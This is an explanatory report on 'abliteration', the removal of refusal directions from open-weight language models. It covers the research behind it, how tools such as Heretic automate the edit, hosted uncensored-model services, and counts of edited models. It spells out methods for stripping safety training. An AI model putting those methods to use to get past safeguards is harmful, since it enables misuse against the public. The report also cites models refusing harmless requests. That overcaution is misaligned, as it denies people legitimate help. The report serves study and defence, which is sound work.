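The edit made little difference to scores on three tests of general ability. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), from 71.8% to 71.5% on ARC (school science) and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). But two of the 13 models had losses too large to be noise. Qwen 7B fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K and by two points on MMLU, and Yi 34B lost 1.4 points on MMLU.

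TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, was the exception. All 13 models scored 1.0 to 5.9 points lower after the edit. One TruthfulQA question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version offered reasons why a government might hide the truth. Correcting a false premise is somewhat like refusing, so it isn't surprising that the edit weakened both. But the direction therefore affects more than refusals, and removing it may make a model more credulous.

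Arditi and colleagues also tested the converse. They added the direction while the models handled 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also declined to list verbs in the present continuous, saying that this would be illegal and unethical. Though absurd, these refusals are good evidence that deleting the direction doesn't merely break something that refusal needs. If it did, adding the direction would not be expected to produce fluent refusals with reasons.

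Two smaller experiments support this explanation. The first tested a known attack in which adding a string of nonsense after a harmful request makes the model comply. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string reduced the signal along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. The second compared four chat models with their base models, which have had no chat or safety training. Each base model's activations already lined up with its chat model's refusal direction on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Safety training therefore seems to connect refusal to a distinction the model had already learned, which may be why removing one direction undoes so much of that training.

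### One direction or several?

A difference of averages always gives one direction, so it can't show that there are no others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for others with a program that starts with a random direction and adjusts it step by step towards three goals. Deleting the direction should make the model answer harmful requests and leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

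The search found directions that removed refusal about as well as the averaged ones and did less damage. Deleting the averaged direction from Qwen 2.5 14B lowered its TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while deleting the direction found by the search lowered it only to 67.9. Across seven models, the drop was 40% smaller on average. Some of the damage in the 2024 results therefore came from using an imprecise direction and was not necessary for removing refusal.

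Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions that work, which they call cones. A cone starts from a few perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ and contains every mixture

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

apart from zero. In the toy model, suppose that (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and everything between them all controlled refusal. Then (0.6, 0.8, 0) would be one of infinitely many refusal directions in a two-dimensional cone. On the Qwen 2.5 family, TUM's *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*, the project's page at the Technical University of Munich, reports that larger models support cones with more dimensions.

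Deleting one direction changes what later layers compute, so it may weaken another direction even when the two are perpendicular. The group therefore also applied a stricter test, in which deleting one direction must not change the other's role in the model, and still found several directions that passed.

None of this contradicts the finding that deleting one direction is enough to stop refusals. By definition, deleting any direction in a cone has that effect. The directions don't act as backups for each other, because a backup would keep the model refusing after another direction was deleted. Each direction is a weak point, which is worse for a developer than having only one.

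The variety of things that models decline to do also challenges the idea of a single refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concern safety, such as refusing to produce hate speech or help with crimes. Others are responses to questions that are incomplete or assume the model has a body. The directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular), and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

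Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma-2 9B had nearly the same effect. The group built a test on which the unsteered model refused half of the requests it should refuse and half of those it should answer. At the strength they report, each direction raised both refusal rates above 90%. Only the style of the refusals varied. A direction made from questions that treat the model as human led it to stress that it wasn't, and one made from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

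To explain this, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The 11 kinds of refusal share a small core of features, and each also has some of its own. Adding any of the directions strengthens the shared features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which two directions found by different methods altered the activations differently but had indistinguishable effects on behaviour.

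Deletion gave less consistent results. Joad and colleagues took requests of all kinds that the models had refused and counted how many the models answered after each deletion. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds undid 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama 3 and 81% in Gemma 2. Deleting a direction computed from a single kind undid far fewer in most cases, and never more than about 14% in Gemma 2.

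These low figures may be unreliable. In this count, the general safety direction undid less than 2% of refusals on Gemma, yet the same paper reports that deleting it made safety refusals collapse and left 30% to 50% of the other kinds in place. Those results are hard to reconcile. Arditi and colleagues had also nearly eliminated refusals of plainly harmful requests in the same Llama 3 model, using a direction made only from harmful and harmless requests. Together, the two papers support only the weaker claim that the requests averaged to make the direction help determine which refusals disappear.

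### Recognising harm and refusing are different things

Arditi and colleagues couldn't tell whether their direction represents refusal or harm. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the subtraction captured both differences.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared activations at the last word of the user's request and at the last marker after it. At the last word, activations for harmful requests resembled each other whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the last marker, activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Removing the markers also lowered Llama-3 8B's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

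Each place yields its own direction, and in Llama 2 the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one can make a model refuse, so refusals alone don't show that the directions have different functions. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from the correct "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction left it at "No", which is also a kind of refusal. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

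A model that has stopped refusing probably still represents harmful requests as harmful. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal at the last word hardly changed. Ablation might affect this signal differently from fine-tuning, though the subtraction results suggest that the signal would survive.

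A model's knowledge also seems to be separate from its refusals. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Llama-3.1 8B often refused the questions in open form but almost never refused them in multiple-choice form, where it did about as well on the questions it would otherwise have refused as on the rest. Removing the refusal direction left its choice of letter essentially unchanged, so the edit neither added nor removed the knowledge this test measures. The researchers consider the same evidence from a second model, Qwen3-8B, only suggestive.

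Refusal may also depend on the model's persona, upstream of the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a direction for a compliant persona that suppresses refusals. It does not seem to work by cancelling the refusal direction, since the cosine similarity between the two was only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. Opposite directions would have a similarity of −1.

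### What the disagreement changes in practice

The dispute over whether other refusal directions exist matters little to someone who wants a model to comply with plainly harmful requests, because removing one well-chosen direction was enough in all 13 of the 2024 models. It matters more for the refusals that remain. Someone who makes a direction from requests about crimes may find that the model still declines to give legal advice, and a test that uses only requests about crimes won't reveal this. Two abliterated copies of the same model can therefore behave differently, and a refusal rate is hard to interpret without the list of requests used to measure it.

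If many directions in a cone stop refusals and some do less damage than others, a program can search for a better one. The TruthfulQA results suggest that the improvement is worthwhile, so the 2024 benchmark losses are a poor guide to how much damage a careful edit must do.

The added complexity does little to help developers. A defence that protects the averaged direction would leave the rest of the cone exposed, and the persona result suggests that attackers have routes outside it. The harmfulness signal is more promising for defenders because it remains even when the model doesn't refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads this signal before the model starts to answer. Of the harmful requests reworded as persuasion that got past Qwen2 7B, it caught 75%, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for the purpose, caught 17.8%. On requests hidden inside jailbreak templates,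 the detector caught 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%. A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers could use such a detector even if the model no longer refuses, but a home user can leave it off like any other filter.

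## How did the method become a tool that anyone can run?

When Arditi and colleagues posted their finding on 27 April 2024, few hobbyists could have reproduced it. Doing so meant following the algebra, writing code that reads and changes a model's internals, finding by trial and error where and how strongly to edit, and owning or renting a graphics card large enough for the model. Other people then removed these obstacles one at a time. By September 2026, a person without relevant skills or special hardware could type a request into a web page and get an answer from an edited model.

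### A library, a tutorial and ready-made copies

A hobbyist who publishes as FailSpy packaged the method as a library, so people could call its functions instead of turning the post's formulas into code themselves. Maxime Labonne's tutorial *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* appeared on Hugging Face on 13 June 2024, 47 days after the post and a few days before the full paper. The equivalent step for control vectors, from paper to repeng, had taken almost four months. The tutorial has 918 upvotes on Hugging Face.

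Tutorial readers needed to know what the edit does but didn't need to derive it. They still needed suitable hardware and had to choose the settings. Results depended on which layer the user took the direction from and how strongly they applied the edit. Young also notes large differences in how capable models remained after being edited with different tools. A user who chose poor settings could end up with a model that still refused or no longer wrote sensible text, and might not know which setting had caused the problem.

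Most people didn't have to do any of this because someone else had already edited the model. The account huihui-ai, for example, has published abliterated copies of many open-weight models, using a method it describes as a crude proof of concept. Anyone with a computer that can run the original model can download and run the edited copy.

### What Heretic automates

Weidmann released Heretic in 2025. Its main contribution was to choose the settings automatically. According to WXXI News, a user only has to give it two lines of instructions.

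Someone editing a model by hand would make a change, try some requests, read the answers, adjust a setting and start again. Heretic automates this loop, trying many versions of the edit and scoring each on two measures.

One count is the number of refusals left. The program puts harmful requests to the edited model and looks for stock refusal phrases in the opening of each answer. The other is the distance from the original model, which it measures on harmless requests as the KL divergence of the first token:

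$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $i$ as the first token of its answer, and $q_i$ is the probability that the edited model gives to the same token. If the two models give identical probabilities, every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so $D$ is 0.

Suppose the answer to a harmless request can start with only three words, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A gentle edit changes these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a divergence of about 0.02. A rough edit changes them to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, a divergence of about 0.60. After the rough edit, the model usually starts with a word that the original rarely chose, so the edit has probably changed more than refusals.

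The two counts pull against each other, because a stronger edit tends to remove more refusals and also to move the model further from the original. Four invented versions show how the search handles this:

| Version | Refusals left, per 100 harmful requests | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.02 |
| B | 8 | 0.15 |
| C | 3 | 0.90 |
| D | 12 | 0.40 |

Version D refuses more often than B and is further from the original model, so there is no reason to keep it. None of the other three is better than another on both measures. A user who wants as few refusals as possible might choose C, but most would probably prefer B, which leaves five more refusals than C but stays much closer to the original.

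Trying every combination of settings would take far too long, so Heretic uses a standard optimisation method called the tree-structured Parzen estimator. It compares the settings that have scored well so far with those that have scored badly, then tries more like the good ones. The search relies only on these scores, so the user doesn't have to understand why one layer works better than another.

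Arditi and colleagues had already chosen their directions by scoring candidates in a similar way. Heretic extended the search to the strength of the edit and made the whole process available as a program that people could use without reading the paper.

Both scores are easy to compute but only approximate what users care about. A model can avoid every stock refusal phrase and still not help, and an unchanged first word is weak evidence of the quality of the next five hundred. Young cites an unreviewed comparison by a Heretic contributor in which phrase matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests, while a language model judging the same kind of output found more than 33. A search that optimises the phrase count may therefore leave more refusals than its score indicates.

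Later versions removed smaller obstacles. Three months after the first release, Weidmann, posting as -p-e-w-, announced in *Heretic 1.2 released* that the program could work on quantised models and use 70% less graphics memory. A saving of that size would cut the requirement for a model with 8 billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to less than 5, an amount that many gaming computers have. The same version could also handle a broad range of models that take images as well as text, and resume an interrupted search.

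Version 1.3 followed on 5 May 2026, according to AutoKaam's *Heretic 1.3 Ships Reproducible Runs, Bleeds the Fork-Cloners* (2026). When a user publishes an edited model, this version can also publish a record of the software, drivers and graphics card used to make it, so that someone else can rebuild exactly the same file. Until then, people who downloaded an abliterated model mostly had to trust its maker's account of how it was made. Weidmann accused a competitor of secretly running a copy of Heretic.

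### Projected, norm-preserving and optimised edits

While the tools became easier to use, hobbyists and researchers also changed the edit itself. Most of the changes try to do less damage.

Part of the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests may point along the harmless average itself, and deleting that part disturbs activations the model uses for ordinary requests. Projected abliteration first removes that part from the refusal direction, then deletes only the remainder. Surgical refusal ablation extends the same idea to directions that represent the model's skills or writing style.

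Norm-preserving abliteration deals with a different side effect. Deleting a direction from a weight matrix changes the length of its rows of numbers, which changes the strength of the layer's output. The later layers were trained on outputs of the original strength, so this variant scales each row back to its original length after the deletion. For example, if the deletion turns the row (3, 4), which has a length of 5, into (0, 4), the variant changes it to (0, 5). Heretic has offered this option since version 1.2.

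Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), the default in Heretic 2.0, edits the weights by optimisation and, like other optimisation-based edits, doesn't start from a direction. In each part of the model that it edits, it searches for a limited correction to the weights that would make the outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless requests, without changing the outputs for harmless requests.

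A toy model with two numbers in its residual stream shows how these aims differ. Suppose harmless requests average (4, 0) and harmful ones average (5, 2), so the refusal direction points along the difference, (1, 2). The harmless average points along (1, 0), and removing that part from the refusal direction leaves (0, 2).

| Edit | Harmless average becomes | Harmful average becomes |
|---|---|---|
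| Plain deletion along (1, 2) | (3.2, −1.6) | (3.2, −1.6) |
| Projected deletion along (0, 2) | (4, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Optimised correction | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |

Plain deletion removes the average difference between the two kinds of request, but it also shifts the harmless ones, possibly to values that the later layers don't normally receive. Projected deletion leaves the harmless requests unchanged but keeps a small difference, which could still lead a later layer to produce a refusal. The optimised correction removes the difference without shifting the harmless requests in this example, because it only has to fit two points in two dimensions. A real model has thousands of dimensions and has to handle far more requests than the search includes, so ARA can only approximate this result, and Young warns that it may fit its own set of prompts too closely.

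ARA is closer to training than the 2024 edit was, but it still doesn't need examples of harmful answers. It would also work on a refusal mechanism that had no single direction, so it doesn't depend on the finding that made abliteration possible. ARA's developer presents it as a solution for the newest models, on which directional edits often fail. When Young tested that claim, the results varied by model family.

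Other toolkits compete with Heretic. Gabliteration removes several directions at once. *OBLITERATUS*, a news item about the toolkit of that name, describes a list of 116 supported models and a six-stage pipeline that runs from loading a model to checking that its main abilities have survived. Some programmers who looked at the toolkit's documentation suspected that many of its techniques were untested and would leave models badly broken. People could also use the better-known variants before anyone had carefully measured their effects. Young found that hobbyists had documented projection and norm preservation mainly in blog posts, and that ARA had no published evaluation.

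### An edited model on someone else's computer

Automation doesn't help people whose computers can't run the model. The best open-weight models, like the one antirez built DS4 to run, are too large for most home computers.

Abliteration.ai, a company founded in Palo Alto in 2025, rents out access instead. On 31 August 2026 it launched a model based on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released that month, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The company used orthogonalisation, another name for the 2024 weight edit. It had probably been selling access to earlier models, because this one is called abliterated-model-large-v2 and Gizmodo describes it as the company's latest, though some headlines presented the launch as the start of the service.

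Customers can use the model in a web browser or through an API, which lets other programs send it requests. The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises compatibility with OpenAI's API, so programmers whose software already uses an OpenAI model should be able to switch with few changes. The company says its intended customers include red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), trust and safety departments, and defence contractors. Gizmodo suggests that the company also wants developers who were annoyed when Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about biology and computer security.

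SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* summarizes a TechCrunch report. In it, a co-founder called Devon argues that defenders can "move as fast as possible" if they can imitate attackers. Some security firms find such models useful for advanced red-teaming, though others prefer to fine-tune a model themselves. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. At the time, the company had no robust way to verify who its customers were.

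The hosted service removes the last technical obstacles, but it also gives the company running it some of the control that developers lose when they release a model's weights. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) explains that the company doesn't offer its edited weights for download. It can therefore change the model, block requests or close an account. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, and the company offers a moderation layer in which customers can set their own rules. The company promises on its home page not to retain data by default, but customers can't verify this. Someone planning a serious crime would have good reason to run a model at home instead, even if it were worse.

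The weights are private, so outsiders can't check the company's claims that it made the edit itself and that GLM-5.3's reasoning and coding abilities "carry over unchanged". The second claim is unlikely to be exactly true, because Arditi and colleagues found small losses even in their most successful edits.

The price is hard to establish. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a subscription, but it also says the service strips the safeguards from major models in under ten minutes. That sounds like a newspaper's test of Heretic in May, since a hosted service provides models whose safeguards have already been removed. Companies that sell access through an API also usually charge by the amount of text. Twenty dollars a month is plausible for some form of access, but the only source for it is weak.

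### What the cost figures measure

The newspaper test comes from The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times article. The reporters used Heretic on Meta's Llama 3.3 and needed less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware. Weidmann told them that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These claims and the earlier ones measure different things:

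| Who makes the claim | Claim | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues, 2024 | Under $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters | Computing time for one edit |
| Young, 2026 | A few hundred prompts and one graphics card | Materials and equipment |
| The Irish Times, May 2026 | Under ten minutes | One edit by reporters |
| Weidmann, who makes Heretic, May 2026 | 90 minutes after a model's release | Speed of an expert with his own tool |
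| WXXI News, May 2026 | As little as a few minutes | The fastest cases |
| Schwartz, who sells safety testing, May 2026 | A laptop for about $400 | Price of a machine |
| Mills, September 2026 | $20 a month | Use of a hosted model |

The $5 figure is the price of renting a powerful machine for a short time, while $400 is the price of buying a weak one. It doesn't follow that a cheap laptop can edit every model in a few minutes. Meta's Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and takes up about 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so the reporters probably used something more powerful than a $400 laptop.

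All these figures are small, and most of the people behind them have a reason to want them small. Weidmann is proud of his program, and Schwartz's company has more to sell if the danger is near. The reporters and Arditi and colleagues have less at stake, but their figures also point to a cheap edit, and the exact amount hardly matters if it is below the price of a video game.

The skill required has fallen further than the price of computing. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removing safety features may once have taken a more informed and persistent actor, but "nowadays it's much easier for the average person". Schwartz's contrast between senior data scientists and laptop owners omits an intermediate stage. From June 2024, an amateur programmer with a free weekend could have followed Labonne's tutorial. Heretic brought in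 people who would have found the tutorial too difficult or tedious.

Most users pay none of these costs because they download a model that someone else has edited. If one person spends $5 editing a model and a thousand people download it, the edit costs half a cent per download, compared with 20 cents if that person had spent $200 on fine-tuning. Running the edited model at home costs users the same as running any other model. A file with 8 billion weights at 4 bits takes about five minutes to download at 100 megabits a second.

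Faster, easier editing matters more to the people who make the copies. Hobbyists had reason to reserve it for popular models when an edit took a weekend. Now that it takes minutes and two lines of instructions, they can edit every new release in every size, often on the day it comes out, and try another variant if the first fails. A user who wants an unlocked copy of an obscure model no longer has to wait for an expert to take an interest in it, and can make one at home if the model is small enough.

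## How many abliterated models are there, and who makes them?

In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. The number of different edits is probably much smaller, because many listings are compressed copies of a model that someone else edited. Other counts are as high as 15,000, mostly because the people who made them counted different things.

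### What each count includes

The lowest recent figure comes from NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. In September 2026 it put the number of abliterated models at more than 5,000 and rising. This is consistent with the higher May figure, and NCITE may have used an older or more cautious number.

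Two academic studies from 2025 counted uncensored models of every kind, including those fine-tuned to refuse less. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) used a program to search the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for 18 keywords. By 9 September 2025 it had found 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each). The keywords included "uncensored" and the stem "abliterat", but also "roleplay" and the stem "unlock". A role-playing model, or one whose description promised to unlock better reasoning, could count even if it refused as often as the original. According to the preprint, the program then removed image and speech models but kept anything it couldn't classify. The search also missed uncensored models that used none of the keywords, so the total could be too high or too low.

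In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to find uncensored models that aren't openly described as uncensored. They collected 17,104 candidates, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and "lewd", and built a graph linking each model to the models and training data it came from. They then trained a neural network on 1,218 models they had labelled uncensored and 1,218 they had labelled safety-trained. The network classified every other model using its description and its neighbours in the graph. For example, the description of ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B doesn't mention refusals, but it states that the model was trained on a collection of harmful text.

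This method identified 11,598 uncensored models as of 1 July 2025. It classified 98.9% of the labelled models correctly, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching, which is a reason to be careful with counts based on keywords. But the labels came largely from makers' own tags and descriptions, so the test measures agreement with those more than it measures how the models behave. Lin and colleagues defined an uncensored model as one without proper safeguards, whether or not anyone had removed them, so their total includes old models such as GPT-Neo, which never learned to refuse.

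Lin and colleagues gave harmful requests to 84 models they considered uncensored, and 69% of the answers contained no stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% for 22 safety-trained models. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% of them on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. So models labeled uncensored usually do refuse less often. However, Sokhansanj chose only models that appeared to have had their safeguards weakened, which makes this result weak evidence about other models.

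The largest count is an online catalogue's own claim to list more than 15,000 models from over 3,600 authors. The catalogue includes every quantised version and repackaging, and it also classes some fine-tuned models as abliterated.

| Count | Date | What it covers | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 600 | 2024 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | WXXI News |
| 11,598 | July 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, including some that nobody had altered | Lin and colleagues |
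| 8,608 | September 2025 | Repositories that matched safety-related keywords | Sokhansanj |
| Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | WXXI News |
| More than 5,000 | September 2026 | Abliterated models | NCITE |
| More than 15,000 | Undated | Abliterated models, some fine-tuned ones, and every repackaged copy | An online catalogue |

### How one edit becomes many listings

The same abliterated model can appear on Hugging Face several times, because anyone can convert it and each conversion gets its own page. For example, the account huihui-ai abliterated and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Another account, tensorblock, then converted the result to GGUF and published it under a name that credits huihui-ai.

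Some accounts put several levels of rounding on one page, while others publish a separate page for each. One listing in Sokhansanj's test sample contains only a 5-bit copy of an abliterated Qwen model. An account that published five levels this way would add five listings, but apart from small effects of rounding, all five copies would respond to harmful requests in the same way. These copies help hobbyists whose computers are short of memory, but counting them is a poor way to measure how often people remove refusals.

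Lin and colleagues sorted their models by how the makers had produced them:

| Method | Models |
|---|---|
| Compression of an existing uncensored model | 8,647 |
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 |
| Merging several models into one | 744 |
| Abliteration | 548 |

Compressed copies make up about three quarters of the total. If the same share held for the 6,000 listings of May 2026, those listings would represent about 1,500 different edits. This is only a rough guess, because the share may have changed now that Heretic has made editing a model almost as easy as compressing one.

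People also make many separate edits of a popular base model. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B* compares 23 abliterated variants of one small Google model. If each variant also had three compressed copies, there would be 92 listings in total.

### Has abliteration overtaken fine-tuning?

In mid-2025, abliterated models made up 19% of the models that Lin and colleagues sorted, excluding compressed copies, and fine-tuned models outnumbered them by about three to one. By May 2026, abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumbered those unlocked by other methods, according to NCITE research that WXXI News reported.

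Such a quick reversal is plausible. Heretic became more popular on GitHub from February 2026, and fine-tuning hasn't become easier to the same degree.

Part of the reversal could still come from differences in counting. Lin and colleagues classed a quantised copy of an abliterated model as compression, but a search for "abliterated" counts it as another abliterated model. This may be why the 2024 figure of about 600 is higher than the 548 they found in July 2025. The search also favours abliteration because people who make abliterated models usually put the word in the name, while fine-tuned models have names like Eileithyia-20b that don't identify the method. NCITE did not explain in its April announcement or in September how it had sorted the models, so it is hard to tell how much of abliteration's lead is real.

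NCITE also describes uncensored models as less likely to refuse and abliterated models as having no guardrails at all. Tests by Lin and colleagues don't support that ranking. Lin and colleagues sampled 12 models made by each method and found no refusal phrase in 68% of the abliterated models' answers, against 78% for the trained and fine-tuned ones. Twelve models are too few to show that fine-tuning removes refusals better, but the results do show that abliterated models can refuse.

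### Growth and the choice of base model

People published uncensored models well before abliteration existed. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new ones published in April 2023, a year before Arditi and colleagues posted their result, and 872 in March 2025. These figures include compressed copies, so part of the increase reflects the growing habit of publishing a model in many sizes.

Sokhansanj also found rapid growth, mostly in the second half of 2024, followed by a slowdown in 2025. Growth tended to accelerate after major open-weight releases, and Sokhansanj attributes the slowdown to a shortage of notable new models. The number of abliterated models still grew about tenfold between 2024 and May 2026.

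The models that people alter are mostly the ones that are already popular with home users. About half of Sokhansanj's repositories, 4,386 of them, derive from Meta's Llama. Lin and colleagues found a similar share, 2,820 of the 5,294 models whose files gave an architecture, with Mistral second at 1,158. These are totals over several years, so they understate recent changes. Sokhansanj compared repositories from before and after 1 March 2025:

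| Base family | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16.6% | 32.1% |
| Gemma (Google) | 4.2% | 11.9% |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 3.5% | 1.4% |

Sokhansanj suggests that Phi models became less popular because their safeguards are harder to remove. That may be right, but the study didn't test any Phi models, and hobbyists might have preferred the newer Qwen and Gemma models for other reasons.

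The most common size is 8.1 billion parameters, with about 1,750 repositories. A model of that size fits on a good gaming graphics card even at 16 bits per weight.

### A few busy accounts

The 8,608 repositories belong to 1,303 accounts, but a handful of these do most of the publishing. One account, mradermacher, has 1,593 repositories, or 18.5% of the total, and received over 9.2 million downloads. The top accounts have an even larger share of the downloads than of the repositories:

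| Accounts | Share of tracked downloads |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 60.6% |
| Top 10 | 76.8% |
| Top 20 | 85.8% |

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* states in its abstract that the top 5% of accounts received over 60% of downloads. This must be a mistake, because 5% of the 1,303 accounts is 65, and the top 20 alone received 85.8%.

An account that uploads many models may not have removed refusals from any of them. All seven of mradermacher's models in the test sample are GGUF conversions, and Sokhansanj describes several of the largest accounts as belonging to people who routinely convert and host models. The concentration of uploads in a few accounts therefore mainly shows that a few people handle distribution. More people may edit the models, although they also share tools. Of the 548 abliterated models that Lin and colleagues found, 180 came with a reference to the script that made them, and these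 referred to only six different scripts.

Most makers seem to be individuals or small groups, judging by their account names. Hugging Face doesn't require them to identify themselves. Sokhansanj searched company records for the person behind TheBloke, once a leading publisher of quantised models, and found a likely name but couldn't confirm it.

### What the downloads show

The repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads by 9 September 2025, not counting the 837 for which Hugging Face gave no figure. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model two months earlier, or about 179 million in total. Much of the difference comes from unaltered models on their list. Seven of their ten most downloaded models are original releases, with about 73 million downloads between them. The most downloaded is Mistral's base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, with almost 20 million.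 The smaller total is therefore a better guide to demand for altered models, though neither study gives a separate figure for abliterated ones.

Even a small fraction of the 43 million downloads would far exceed the few hundred stars and browser runs recorded for vgel's control vector library. Stars and runs aren't downloads, but the gap between the numbers is too large for that to matter much.

Most uncensored models attract little interest individually. Only 7.9% of the models that Lin and colleagues found had more than 10,000 downloads.

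It is less clear which versions people download. Sokhansanj's study probably missed many quantised downloads, because it read the level of rounding from names and tags instead of checking the files. It found that quantised models make up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, which would mean that most downloads are of full-size files. But 10.1% of all downloads is about 4.4 million, less than half of what mradermacher alone received, and that account seems to publish mainly quantised models.

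Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. Someone who rents a new machine for each session may download the same model dozens of times, and someone who downloads it once may share copies with friends. Hugging Face's figures also omit downloads from other sites, and Lin and colleagues found a third of their uncensored models on at least one of five other platforms. A hosted service could serve many users from a single download, but services offering uncensored models were rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found one such model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a site that sells access to models.

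A download also doesn't show whether anyone ran the file or what they asked it. The makers' descriptions give some idea of the intended uses. Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models with descriptions or tags that mention adult role-play, and 413 that mention offensive computer security. But a general-purpose model can serve either use, and a description doesn't show what people do with the model.

These models are a small share of those on Hugging Face. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on the site, but that total includes image and speech models, so the share among language models must be higher. Lin and colleagues put the number of language models at over 700,000 in June 2024, and their 11,598 uncensored models would be at most 1.7% of those. The fairest comparison would be with all altered copies of the same base models, but neither study counted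 them.

When Sokhansanj collected the data, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads, almost as many as all 8,608 repositories combined.

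## How well does the edit work on current models, and what does it damage?

Arditi and colleagues ran their tests on models from 2024 and earlier. Developers have since changed their models and safety training. Weidmann, who also developed ARA, reports that deleting a direction tends to be "woefully inadequate" on the latest generation. Young tested that claim, and every current model in the test lost most of its refusals to at least one method. The damage varies more, and the usual measurements miss much of it.

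### Old and new releases under the same search

Young used five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same developer, 9 to 23 months apart. The models in four of the pairs have 22 to 32 billion parameters. Those in the fifth pair, from Qwen, have 7 and 4 billion.

Heretic 2.0 edited each model by plain deletion of the averaged direction, by projected deletion that also preserves the lengths of the weight rows, and by ARA. It also tried a method that sorts similar harmful requests into four groups and deletes one direction for each group.

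Each search made 100 attempts. Among those with a first-token KL divergence of at most 0.1, Young picked the one that produced the fewest stock refusal phrases. The chosen model then answered 972 harmful requests held back for the test, and WildGuard, a language model trained to judge such answers, decided which were refusals. These are the percentages of requests that each model refused:

| Model | Unedited | Plain deletion | Projected | Four directions | ARA |
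|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 | 42.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 65.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 41.7 | 10.8 |
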